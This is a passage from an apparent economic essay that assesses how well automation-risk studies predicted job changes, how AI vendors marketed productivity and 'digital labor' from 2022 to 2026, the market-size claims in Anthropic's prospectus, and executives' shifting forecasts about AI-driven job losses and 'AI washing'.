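Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with employment changes in each occupation in the United States from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 per cent in high-risk occupations and 10.9 per cent in the others. The probabilities therefore had some value as a ranking, although employment of personal care aides, a high-risk occupation, nearly doubled to more than 2 million. An older and simpler method, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual, predicted the changes better. Once Coelli and Borland took that sorting into account, Frey and Osborne's probabilities added no statistically significant predictive power.

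The pattern was similar in other countries. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) used the organisation's own risk scores for 21 countries. From 2012 to 2019, employment grew by 6 per cent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 per cent in the safer half. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth overall. Workers with little education became more concentrated in the riskiest occupations, but their employment rate kept pace with that of other groups, largely because their own numbers fell.

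The Bureau of Labor Statistics took a different approach and listed 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples. Together these grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than all jobs, at 6.6 per cent. The results for individual occupations varied enormously:

- telemarketers: down 51 per cent
- computer programmers: down 41 per cent
- heavy truck drivers: up 9 per cent
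- fast food and counter workers: up 30 per cent
- interpreters and translators: up 49 per cent.

Older technology may explain many of the losses. The Bureau separated occupations that earlier computing had probably affected, such as telemarketing, from those where robots and AI were the main threat. Employment grew by 2.7 per cent in the first group and 13.9 per cent in the second. If robots and AI had destroyed more jobs than earlier computing, one would expect the second group to have grown more slowly.

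*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities with employment in 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. High-risk occupations shrank by 3 per cent on average and moderate-risk ones by 6 per cent, while low-risk ones did better. These averages give every occupation equal weight, whatever its size. Without fashion and other models, whose numbers rose by 131 per cent, the high-risk group would also have shrunk by about 6 per cent. The period includes the pandemic, and the sample contains only occupations at the top and bottom of a separate ranking of how useful AI is for each job.

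That ranking, based on people's use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, suggests a different weakness in the 2013 estimate. Frey and Osborne expected creative and social work to resist automation for decades. Broady and colleagues argue that generative AI has since weakened that resistance in both, and that writing, editing and programming are now among the most exposed kinds of work. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until 2033, so large job losses could still occur by then, but many might be in occupations that their classifier rated fairly safe.

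## What AI companies told executives and investors, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next eight months, researchers, bankers and consultants published three large estimates of how generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) could affect work. Companies selling AI soon put the most attractive numbers into their sales material.

### The estimates of 2023

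A team from OpenAI, the research group OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania published *GPTs are GPTs* in March 2023. The title is a pun on "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of model behind ChatGPT, and "general-purpose technology", economists' term for an invention that spreads through the whole economy, as electricity did. Like Frey and Osborne, the team started from the task descriptions in O*NET, but they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task without lowering the quality.

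Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model separately sorted the tasks into three groups: those a chatbot could halve the time for, those that would need extra software built around the model to get the same saving, and those that would hardly change. In an occupation with ten equally important tasks, split two, four and four between these groups, exposure is 20 per cent counting only the chatbot and 60 per cent counting the extra software as well. A middle measure, which gives the tasks that need extra software half weight, puts it at 40 per cent. On the middle measure, about 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent were in occupations with at least half exposed. The team did not try to determine whether the time saved would help these workers or replace them. The human raters also knew the models better than they knew most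 of the jobs.

Economists at Goldman Sachs published their estimate later the same month. They judged which work activities AI could do up to a moderate level of difficulty, and estimated that it could automate about a quarter of work tasks in the United States. Worldwide, they estimated that it could automate work equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs. This figure adds up parts of jobs, so four people who could each hand over a quarter of their work count as one job. For the United States, the bank expected AI to replace only about 7 per cent of workers and to assist another 63 per cent. It also thought AI could raise the world's yearly output by 7 per cent, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years.

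In June, the consulting firm McKinsey followed with a list of 63 business uses of generative AI, such as answering customers' questions or drafting code. It estimated that they would be worth a total of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year if companies adopted them widely. A broader calculation that included time saved across about 850 occupations put the total at $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion. McKinsey acknowledged that the effect on productivity would depend on how the saved time was used.

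News outlets and AI vendors quoted different numbers from the same research. The BBC's headline on the Goldman Sachs report was "AI could replace equivalent of 300 million jobs". Amazon's cloud computing business quoted the report's 7 per cent gain in output, but not the 300 million jobs, on a web page explaining generative AI to potential customers. Vendors who cited McKinsey often used only the top of its range, "up to $4.4 trillion".

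*GPTs are GPTs* predicted fairly well where people would use AI. The later ranking of occupations by Copilot use, which Broady and colleagues relied on, largely agrees with it. The paper's percentages are now badly out of date because the raters were judging the models of early 2023. The 300 million jobs in Goldman Sachs's estimate have not disappeared, but the bank never forecast that they would. Its ten-year period starts only when about half of employers have adopted the technology.

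The estimates of value are more doubtful. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu started from the same exposure data. He counted about 20 per cent of tasks as exposed and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. If AI cuts the total cost of those tasks by about 14 per cent, productivity rises by less than 0.7 per cent in a decade. He estimated that American output would rise by around 1 per cent. So the largest disagreement was over how much automation would be worth paying for. Acemoglu's 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, and AI has since become much cheaper and more capable, so he may well have been too pessimistic. However, in McKinsey's own 2025 survey, only 39 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on their overall profits.

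### An assistant for every employee

Microsoft announced 365 Copilot in March 2023. It put a language model inside Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs, where it could draft emails or summarise a meeting that an employee had missed. The name "Copilot" implied that the employee was still in charge of the work. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, promised that such assistants would "remove the drudgery" from people's jobs.

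Managers would sign the contract, but the product was useless unless their staff agreed to use it. A Microsoft survey had found that 49 per cent of workers worried about AI replacing their jobs, while 70 per cent would hand over as much work to it as they could. A promise to remove drudgery addressed both the fear of being replaced and the wish to hand over work.

Microsoft also gave managers figures for Copilot, which cost $30 a month per user. In a November 2023 study, early users reported saving an average of 14 minutes a day. An employee on $80,000 a year costs about $38 an hour, so the licence pays for itself if it saves 47 minutes a month. Fourteen minutes a day is nearly five hours a month, worth about $190. But as with Hammer's third of a secretary, the company gains only if it can use that time.

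In 2025 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, examined Microsoft's claim that up to 75 per cent of Copilot users were more productive. It concluded that the study behind the claim had measured whether people felt more productive, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis.

By then Microsoft was also promoting agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. In its 2025 report on work, Microsoft described employees as future "agent bosses" and said that 82 per cent of business leaders expected to use "digital labor" to expand their workforce within 12 to 18 months. Describing this as expansion allowed Microsoft to discuss labour without mentioning layoffs.

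### Digital workers for hire

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, made "digital labor" its main slogan. In autumn 2024 it launched Agentforce, a set of agents that answer customers' questions or follow up sales enquiries. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, wrote about "new digital workers" in *Time*, a magazine he owns. In January 2025 he told business leaders at Davos that they were the last generation of chief executives to manage only humans. Blue Prism had sold its office robots as a "digital workforce" years earlier, but those robots followed fixed steps, while Benioff was selling agents that could hold a conversation.

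Salesforce used its own support department to demonstrate its AI product. In September 2025 Benioff told a podcast that he had reduced the department from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because "I need less heads". The company said it had moved many of the people removed to other work. The reduction could persuade executives considering the product that it saved money, but it also gave support workers elsewhere reason to worry about their own jobs.

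Artisan, a small San Francisco company, sold an AI sales representative called Ava, which looked for potential customers and emailed them. In late 2024 the company put up billboards that read "Stop Hiring Humans" and promised that its AI workers would not complain about work-life balance. Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, the chief executive, told the news site SFGate that the advertisements were "somewhat dystopian, but so is AI".

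San Francisco's earlier billboards about touchscreens and the minimum wage were meant to influence a vote, while Artisan's were meant to attract attention. Carmichael-Jack later wrote that he did not really want anyone to stop hiring humans and that the outrage had brought in a lot of business. When Artisan raised $25 million in April 2025, it employed 35 people and was looking to hire 22 more. Its billboards are good evidence that the replacement narrative attracts attention, but not of what Ava could do.

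### Klarna and the work of 700 people

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents and expected the assistant to add $40 million to profits that year. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that the assistant resolved requests in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes before.

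The figure of 700 agents is roughly consistent with Klarna's other figures. Each agent would have handled about 3,300 chats a month, or more than 150 a working day. At 11 minutes a chat, they would have dealt with three or four customers at once, which is common in chat support. But the calculation treats every chat as equally difficult, and the assistant probably took the easier ones. The $40 million comes to about $57,000 per agent, which seems high given that Klarna bought most of its customer service from outside contractors. Any job losses would also have appeared mainly on those contractors' payrolls.

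Both companies benefited from the announcement. OpenAI published the case as an advertisement for its models, and Klarna was preparing to go public at a time when investors were paying much more for AI companies than for lenders.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began a small trial of hiring flexible remote workers so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, though many commentators treated the hiring as proof that it had failed. That November Klarna claimed that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The return to hiring is strong evidence against the claim that customers noticed no difference, but it does little to disprove the claim about how much work the assistant did.

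### Charging for work

Software companies usually charge by the seat, meaning a fixed fee for each employee who uses the product. That became awkward once they claimed their products could replace employees. If Copilot replaces 20 of a customer's 100 licensed users within a year, Microsoft loses a fifth of its Copilot revenue from that customer.

Charging for the work avoids this problem. Salesforce first priced Agentforce at $2 a conversation, and the software company Intercom charged 99 cents each time its agent resolved a customer's problem. Investors liked the idea because companies spend far more on staff than on software. In October 2024, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that AI companies could now target the services market, which they measured in trillions of dollars. In March 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had told investors it planned to charge $2,000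 a month for an agent that did the work of well-paid office staff, and up to $20,000 a month for one that did advanced research.

A $30-a-month licence costs $360 a year, or 0.45 per cent of an $80,000 salary. A seller who instead charges 20 per cent of that salary gets $16,000, about 44 times as much.

Actual spending in 2026 covered most of this range. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that business users of Anthropic's Claude who did not use Claude Code, its programming agent, spent less than $75 a month, while the top 5 per cent of users spent about $1,500. The table compares these prices with an $80,000 salary for a 40-hour week.

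| What the employer pays for | Price a year | Share of salary | Extra work a week needed to cover the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot licence | $360 | 0.45 per cent | 11 minutes |
| Claude without Claude Code | up to $900 | up to 1.1 per cent | up to 27 minutes |
| A fifth of the salary | $16,000 | 20 per cent | 8 hours |
| Claude, top 5 per cent of users | $18,000 | 22.5 per cent | 9 hours |
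| OpenAI's reported office agent | $24,000 | 30 per cent | 12 hours |

Some employers were already paying prices comparable to salaries, but mainly for programming. Programmers often earn well over $80,000, so the real share of salary is smaller. Programming also suits this kind of pricing because a company can quickly check whether code works. For most other office staff, AI still cost about as much as ordinary software. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) also gives the figure of under $75 a month and reports that 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic more than $100,000 a year.

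### Trillions for investors

A company about to sell shares to the public often tells investors its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if it captured the whole market it names. Nobody expects it to, but a large number helps justify a share price far above what current sales would support. In 2019 Uber claimed $6 trillion by counting the value of every mile people travelled by private car or public transport, as Dina recalls in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (2026). Five years later Uber's revenue was $44 billion, less than 1 per cent of that figure.

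In 2026 SpaceX, the rocket company that had merged with Elon Musk's AI business, told investors that its market was worth $28.5 trillion. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would claim a market worth more than $30 trillion. For comparison, Dina cites the $2.4 trillion combined yearly revenue of 191 listed American technology companies.

Anthropic reportedly reached its figure by considering all the work that AI models could do. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, explained the logic to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, arguing that if Claude writes code from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

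On 26 October, Anthropic published its prospectus in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. The company wrote that AI was "transforming cognitive work" and estimated that knowledge workers had produced "more than $40 trillion in economic value" worldwide in 2025, in a passage quoted in Sadki's *Why does Anthropic’s S-1 say almost nothing about the future of education?* (2026). Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* (2026) noted that the figure was larger than the one SpaceX had claimed.

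The rest of the pitch was closer to the productivity narrative. Anthropic wrote about workers as people who would still have jobs in the near future and might recommend its products. Sadki searched the prospectus and found 93 mentions of software developers and Claude Code. Anthropic described the developers as "powerful advocates" for its products inside their companies. Finance came up 64 times, with ready-made agents for tasks such as reviewing company earnings. Anthropic also said teachers would get time back.

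Anthropic mentioned job losses in its prospectus, and its chief executive had already warned about them publicly. But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company treated them, like the other harms it listed, as possible costs to itself. This is partly because a prospectus is meant to warn people who buy shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic also wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible while still claiming a grand mission.

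### Doubts about the arithmetic

Anthropic sells almost worldwide, and yearly world output was about $120 trillion, so comparing the $30 trillion claim with US output alone is a weak objection. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, made that comparison when he called the figure absurd because the whole United States produced $32.5 trillion a year.

The International Labour Organization estimates that workers receive a little over half of the world's income, which would be about $63 trillion. If the $40 trillion were all pay, knowledge workers would earn nearly two-thirds of what the world's workers earn, which is hard to believe when most of those workers are farmers, labourers, shop staff and the like. "Economic value" presumably covers more than pay, such as the profit employers make from the work. In that case, replacing every knowledge worker would free much less than $40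 trillion for employers to spend on AI.

Sellers of AI would also have to share the savings, as 陆 (2026) discusses in *硅谷观察｜Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* ("Anthropic's $30 trillion narrative"), a column in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Suppose AI reduces the cost of some work from $100 to $60. The employer might keep $20 of the $40 saved, while a cloud computing company and the maker of a specialised agent might get $5 each. Competition would pass some of the remaining $10 to customers. Applied to $40 trillion of work, this split would leave AI model companies with at most $4 trillion a year between them, a tenth of the advertised sum but still more than the revenue of the 191 technology companies.

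Falling prices could shrink the sum further. Anthropic told investors that each new model cuts the cost of a task by 25 to 45 per cent. After a 40 per cent cut, customers have to buy two-thirds more work for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same. So far they have bought much more than that, and Armstrong reports that revenue rose from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. But valuing the market at human pay assumes that work will cost as much when machines do it, and Anthropic's price cuts are evidence against that. Brunicki also expects cheaper, specialised models based on open-source systems to take some of the market.

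Anthropic's revenue was still very small compared with the $40 trillion spent on payrolls by late 2026. Its third-quarter revenue of about $16.8 billion comes to $67 billion a year, or 0.17 per cent of that total. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that these payments were less than 0.1 per cent of their expenses. Optimists read this as room to grow, but it could equally mean that large companies had not yet found much work worth handing over to AI.

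Brunicki doubts that professional investors take such totals literally, because they forecast revenue from a company's contracts and products. He thinks small investors are more likely to believe the totals, and they are also the most likely to see them only in a headline.

### Fewer workers or more output

Brunicki's explanation suggests that a $40 trillion market means AI will replace $40 trillion worth of workers, at least where AI does a job from start to finish. It could also mean that knowledge workers would produce more than before and AI companies would take a share of the new output. The $40 trillion figure is consistent with both readings because it only estimates what knowledge work was worth in 2025.

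The price of AI may matter more than the size of the market. A company with 100 employees on $80,000 each can buy Copilot licences for all of them for $36,000 a year, less than half of one salary, without changing anything else. If AI costs $16,000 per employee, the bill is $1.6 million, or 20 salaries. The company could cover that by selling about 20 per cent more work. It could also have 83 people do the work of 100, which would keep its total costs about the same as before. At the higher price, managers therefore have to choose between more output and fewer staff, and more output will be hard to choose if sales are not growing.

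In their most extreme scenario, Anthropic's economists expected AI to raise both output and unemployment. American output reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030, a gain of 32 per cent according to Ferreira (2026) in *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%*, while displaced office workers may have to become electricians or nurses. Owners of capital receive a larger share of output than workers do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario*. In the modest scenario, output reaches $34.1 trillion.

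Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that employees wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person as they adopted AI agents. By August 2026, the agents that staff worked with interactively were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked. Checking the agents' work had become a substantial task, since even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Chakravorti notes that sellers can exaggerate productivity gains by ignoring the work of checking.

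Anthropic used these productivity gains mainly to grow, although junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring than before. Its revenue had grown about thirtyfold in little over a year, so it had plenty of work for more productive employees. Few companies buying Claude could expect their sales to grow that fast.

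## From warnings of job loss to reassurance, 2025 to 2026

While Anthropic was selling Claude to executives as a way to get more done, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning the public that AI could put many people out of work. Other business leaders made similar predictions in 2025 and early 2026. From May 2026 most of them sounded more optimistic, and some news outlets reported that the leaders had admitted they were wrong. But several of the original predictions were narrower than people remembered, and most of their deadlines had not passed.

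### The predictions and their deadlines

Amodei's best-known warning appeared on 28 May 2025 in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). According to the journalists' summary, he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. In his own words, Amodei imagined a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". He therefore combined the replacement and productivity narratives from the start.

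Amodei said he wanted governments and other AI companies to prepare. He suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 per cent of what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model, and redistribute it. Critics accused him of hype. He gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Claude's ability to write code, and saying that AI can do the work of half of all junior office staff also promotes the product. It would be odd to request a tax on his own company if he only wanted publicity, although he risked little by suggesting one while no government was planning it.

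Later accounts exaggerated Amodei's prediction. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, omits "entry-level" and gives it as half of white-collar jobs. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, gives it as all white-collar jobs. Reporters had similarly exaggerated Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent figure.

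In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted a much shorter timeline. He told the *Financial Times* that AI would reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as saying that for people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers, "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months. He was talking about tasks and gave no figure for lost jobs.

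Two essays spread widely in the same month. Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, compared the moment with February 2020, when few people expected the pandemic to change their lives. Fortune (2026) published a version and called it the viral essay of the week. Citrini Research, which writes for investors, then published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional report dated June 2028, when American unemployment has passed 10 per cent. In the story, companies replace well-paid office workers with AI, and those workers spend less. Other companies respond to weaker sales by cutting staff and buying more AI. The Triple Revolution committee had described much the same spiral in 1964. Citrini said its story was a scenario, not a prediction, but shares in several companies it named fell on the next trading day.

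| Date | Who said it, and to whom | What would happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei, to a news site | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| June 2025 | Andy Jassy, to Amazon's staff | Amazon expects to have fewer corporate employees | "the next few years" |
| February 2026 | Suleyman, to a newspaper | AI will fully automate most professional tasks done at a computer | February to August 2027 |
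| February 2026 | Citrini Research, to investors | Unemployment passes 10 per cent in one scenario | June 2028 |

By December 2026 only the earliest of these dates, the start of Amodei's range, had passed.

### Memos to staff

Chief executives also talked to their own employees about AI and jobs. In April 2025 Tobias Lütke of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told staff to explain why AI could not do the work before asking to hire anyone. Later that month Luis von Ahn of Duolingo, a language-learning company, wrote that the company would "gradually stop using contractors to do work that AI can handle". After users complained online, he said that Duolingo was still hiring employees as fast as before.

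Lütke and von Ahn were giving instructions, which can reduce employment without layoffs or any announcement of job cuts. If a tenth of a company's staff leave each year and managers can justify replacing only half of them, the company will be 5 per cent smaller after a year.

In a June 2025 memo, Jassy told Amazon's staff that the company would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others, and that it was hard to know how this would balance out over time. For the next few years, however, he wrote, "we expect that this will reduce our total corporate workforce" (quoted in *CEOs Look to AI to Replace Workers*). Six weeks later he told investors that AI would make employees' jobs more enjoyable, according to *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to 'embrace' AI* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

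Amazon later laid off 16,000 people and said its use of AI was not the reason. It said it wanted fewer layers of management and a livelier company culture (Bindley, 2026, *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*, Wall Street Journal). Rogelberg nevertheless lists Amazon among the companies that cited AI for layoffs. Anyone who counts AI layoffs has to decide whether to include a company that predicts cuts because of AI, makes cuts and then denies the connection.

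### Counting layoffs attributed to AI

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and sorts them by the reasons the employers give. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that this is not an independent measure of what caused each cut. The firm also counts planned cuts that may take years to carry out, and it cannot count people companies never hired.

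*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reports that employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI from January to November 2026, or 21 per cent of all cuts. That was 160 per cent more than a year earlier, and two-thirds of all the cuts attributed to AI since Challenger began counting them separately in 2023.

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts for all reasons in 2026, down 41 per cent from 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Cuts for reasons other than AI fell by about half, partly because government job cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025. If all non-AI cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share of total cuts in 2026 would have been about 11 per cent instead of 21.

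The monthly pattern is odd for a count that is supposed to track a technology.

| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Average a month |
|---|---|---|
| January to July | 112,713 | 16,100 |
| August to October | 8,700 | 2,900 |
| November | 20,992 | 21,000 |

A few large announcements, rather than changes in AI's capability, can explain swings as large as those between August and November. In November the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 job cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. This one multi-year plan probably made up most of the consumer-products figure and much of the AI figure.

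Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, found the change in which companies were citing AI more interesting than the total. Technology companies had dominated the earlier announcements, but those in November came from "consumer products makers and insurers", as quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Even so, 142,393 cuts in 11 months is about 13,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people a month.

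### The charge of AI washing

In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut its workforce from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000 and said that AI tools had changed how to run a company. Block's shares jumped. Interest.co.nz reports that critics accused Dorsey of AI washing, which means blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Block had employed fewer than 4,000 people in 2019 and had hired quickly during the pandemic.

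The Australian software company WiseTech announced 2,000 job cuts in the same month, nearly a third of its staff. Its chief executive said that recent AI models had been a tipping point for the industry. The company's shares rose by almost 11 per cent, perhaps simply because investors liked the savings. Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, thinks companies also benefit from attributing cuts to AI. He told Jose and Chen (2026), in *Australian companies face 'AI washing' claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring*, that cutting jobs to reduce costs may draw criticism, whereas the same cuts look innovative as part of an "AI transformation".

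Qantas, Australia's largest airline, is the critics' clearest case. In November 2026 it said it would cut 850 jobs and move some office functions abroad, mainly to India, in an AI-driven overhaul with the consultants Accenture. Accenture would later transform the work with AI and automation. Gal asked why the work had to go to other employees first if AI was making the jobs redundant. The economist John Quiggin (2026) raised the same objection in *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?* and called the decision "a simple case of offshoring". People in India would still be doing the work when the Australians left. AI might still be a reason for choosing Accenture, since Qantas could argue that an outside specialist can automate office work more easily than an airline can.

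Qantas said it would consult the unions and look for other positions for affected staff, but it did not respond to the charge of AI washing. Nine months earlier, in February, it had removed 30 head-office positions, and the Australian Services Union said the airline had told it that AI would replace them. Qantas said this was untrue (Croft, 2026, *Qantas denies replacing head office jobs with AI*). In November the same union made the opposite complaint, that AI was not taking the jobs, and accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs".

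National Australia Bank (NAB) announced job cuts in October 2026 and said that AI had not driven the decision. 4BC's *Mass job cuts and AI excuses* puts the number of cuts at 2,500. Quiggin believes the bank. He writes that it has announced mass sackings in most years since 2010, yet its total number of employees has stayed the same because it also keeps hiring.

Some companies cut jobs because of AI without having AI do the work, so these cuts are poor evidence that AI can do the employees' jobs. Atlassian, another Australian software company, said that cutting a tenth of its staff would help pay for investment in AI and for sales to large customers, according to EconoTimes' *NAB, Qantas, Canva and Atlassian Announce Workforce Changes* (2026). Meta began laying off 8,000 people in May 2026, and Bindley describes such layoffs as a way to free money for AI. Quiggin sees a danger to the design-software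 company Canva from outside, because people who once paid for Canva to make a poster can now get an AI system to produce one in seconds.

These cases differ in what happens to the work afterwards. IBM's chief executive said that AI agents had replaced several hundred people in human resources while the company's total employment rose. This is the kind of replacement Amodei warned about, but on a small scale and with hiring elsewhere in the company. At Qantas other people do the work, and at Meta some of it may stop. Challenger's count cannot separate these cases because it uses only the reason an employer announces.

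Even people who sell AI complained about the practice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that almost every company making cuts was blaming AI "whether or not it really is about AI" (Business Chief, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, called the explanation "just too lazy". Both men had an interest in separating their products from layoffs, but their complaint is consistent with the Qantas case.

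### The change of tone in May and June 2026

Amodei changed his emphasis at an Anthropic briefing for financial companies in New York on 5 May 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). He argued that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Commentators connected this with the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became cheaper and people used much more of it.

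Under Amodei's argument, jobs survive only if customers want far more of the work. Suppose 100 people do a job and AI takes over 90 per cent of it.

| Amount of work customers buy | People needed |
|---|---|
| The same as before | 10 |
| Twice as much | 20 |
| Five times as much | 50 |
| Ten times as much | 100 |

Customers might well buy ten times as much software if it became much cheaper, but they are unlikely to want ten times as many audits, since a company needs its accounts checked only once a year. The remark is therefore compatible both with everybody keeping their job and with nine people in ten losing theirs. Amodei seems to have understood this, as Bindley quotes him saying that businesses could do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or more work with the same resources, which "requires creativity".

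Three weeks later, Altman made a plainer concession in an interview with Matt Comyn, the chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Altman said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". According to Mousicos, he said that his "intuitions were just off". Comyn's bank had cut 300 jobs earlier in the year while announcing a programme to prepare its staff for AI.

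Altman also said he had tried letting AI answer his messages and emails, but decided to answer them himself again because people care about dealing with other people. This is weak evidence about anyone else's job, since few employees can choose which parts of their work to keep. He did not rule out large job losses later. He had also been less gloomy than Amodei from the start, saying in June 2025 that many jobs would go away but that people had always been good at finding new things to do.

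On 8 June, Suleyman said he expected AI to help office workers complete tasks, and did not expect it to replace their roles. He presented this as a clarification of his February statement. That statement had also been about tasks, but in it he had said that AI would "fully" automate most of them, not just help workers do them. His June prediction was therefore considerably weaker.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also said that if companies raised people's productivity faster than they automated work, "in theory there should be more jobs in the future, not less". In January 2025 he had predicted that Meta and other companies would probably have AI that year that could do a mid-level engineer's job. Jassy had spoken about AI creating new jobs as early as February 2026, so Amazon changed its message before the others did. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, had said in 2025 that AI would replace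 "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." In 2026 Ford hired several hundred engineers because it was worried about the quality of work it had automated.

Some leaders had few earlier warnings to retract. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in Paris in June that AI would cause "a labour shortage". The Next Web's *Big Tech spent two years warning AI would take your job* treats this remark as part of the reversal, but Bindley notes that Bezos had been predicting new jobs from AI for years. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs had been calling the panic exaggerated since at least late 2025. Huang is harder to classify. He criticised people who had told students not to become radiologists, a profession that is now short of staff, but Gizmodo found his own 2025 statements not very different from the predictions he was now attacking.

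Despite his optimism, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that there was a "decent possibility" that AI would cause "significant enduring job loss" whatever anyone did to soften it, as quoted in *Anthropic's Amodei Advocates for AI-Related Job Displacement Plan* (2026). He denied being a "prophet of doom", but thought such losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI imitates human thinking so broadly. In a passage quoted by Business Today (2026), he wrote that companies and governments should do all they could to prevent them. He also compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The essay contradicts reports from May that he had admitted he was wrong.

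Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in the same month, with different measures for different levels of unemployment. At around 5 per cent, it proposed giving people investment accounts and topping up the pay of those who have to take lower-paid jobs. At around 10 per cent, it proposed longer unemployment benefits and said it would support regulations to slow down the replacement of workers. It argued that these regulations would have to cover every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors. A third group of measures would apply if the connection between work and income broke down altogether.

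In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher in a year. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) sees a sharp tension between McCrory and his chief executive, Amodei. Their statements can both be true, since McCrory was writing about the next 12 months and Amodei's forecast range extends to 2030. Having both statements still suited Anthropic, because McCrory could reassure the public and Amodei could say that he had warned them.

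### What other chief executives expected

The consulting firm EY-Parthenon asked chief executives whether investment in AI would significantly reduce their workforce. Bindley reports that about 46 per cent thought so in January 2025, and that the figure had fallen to 20 per cent by May 2026.

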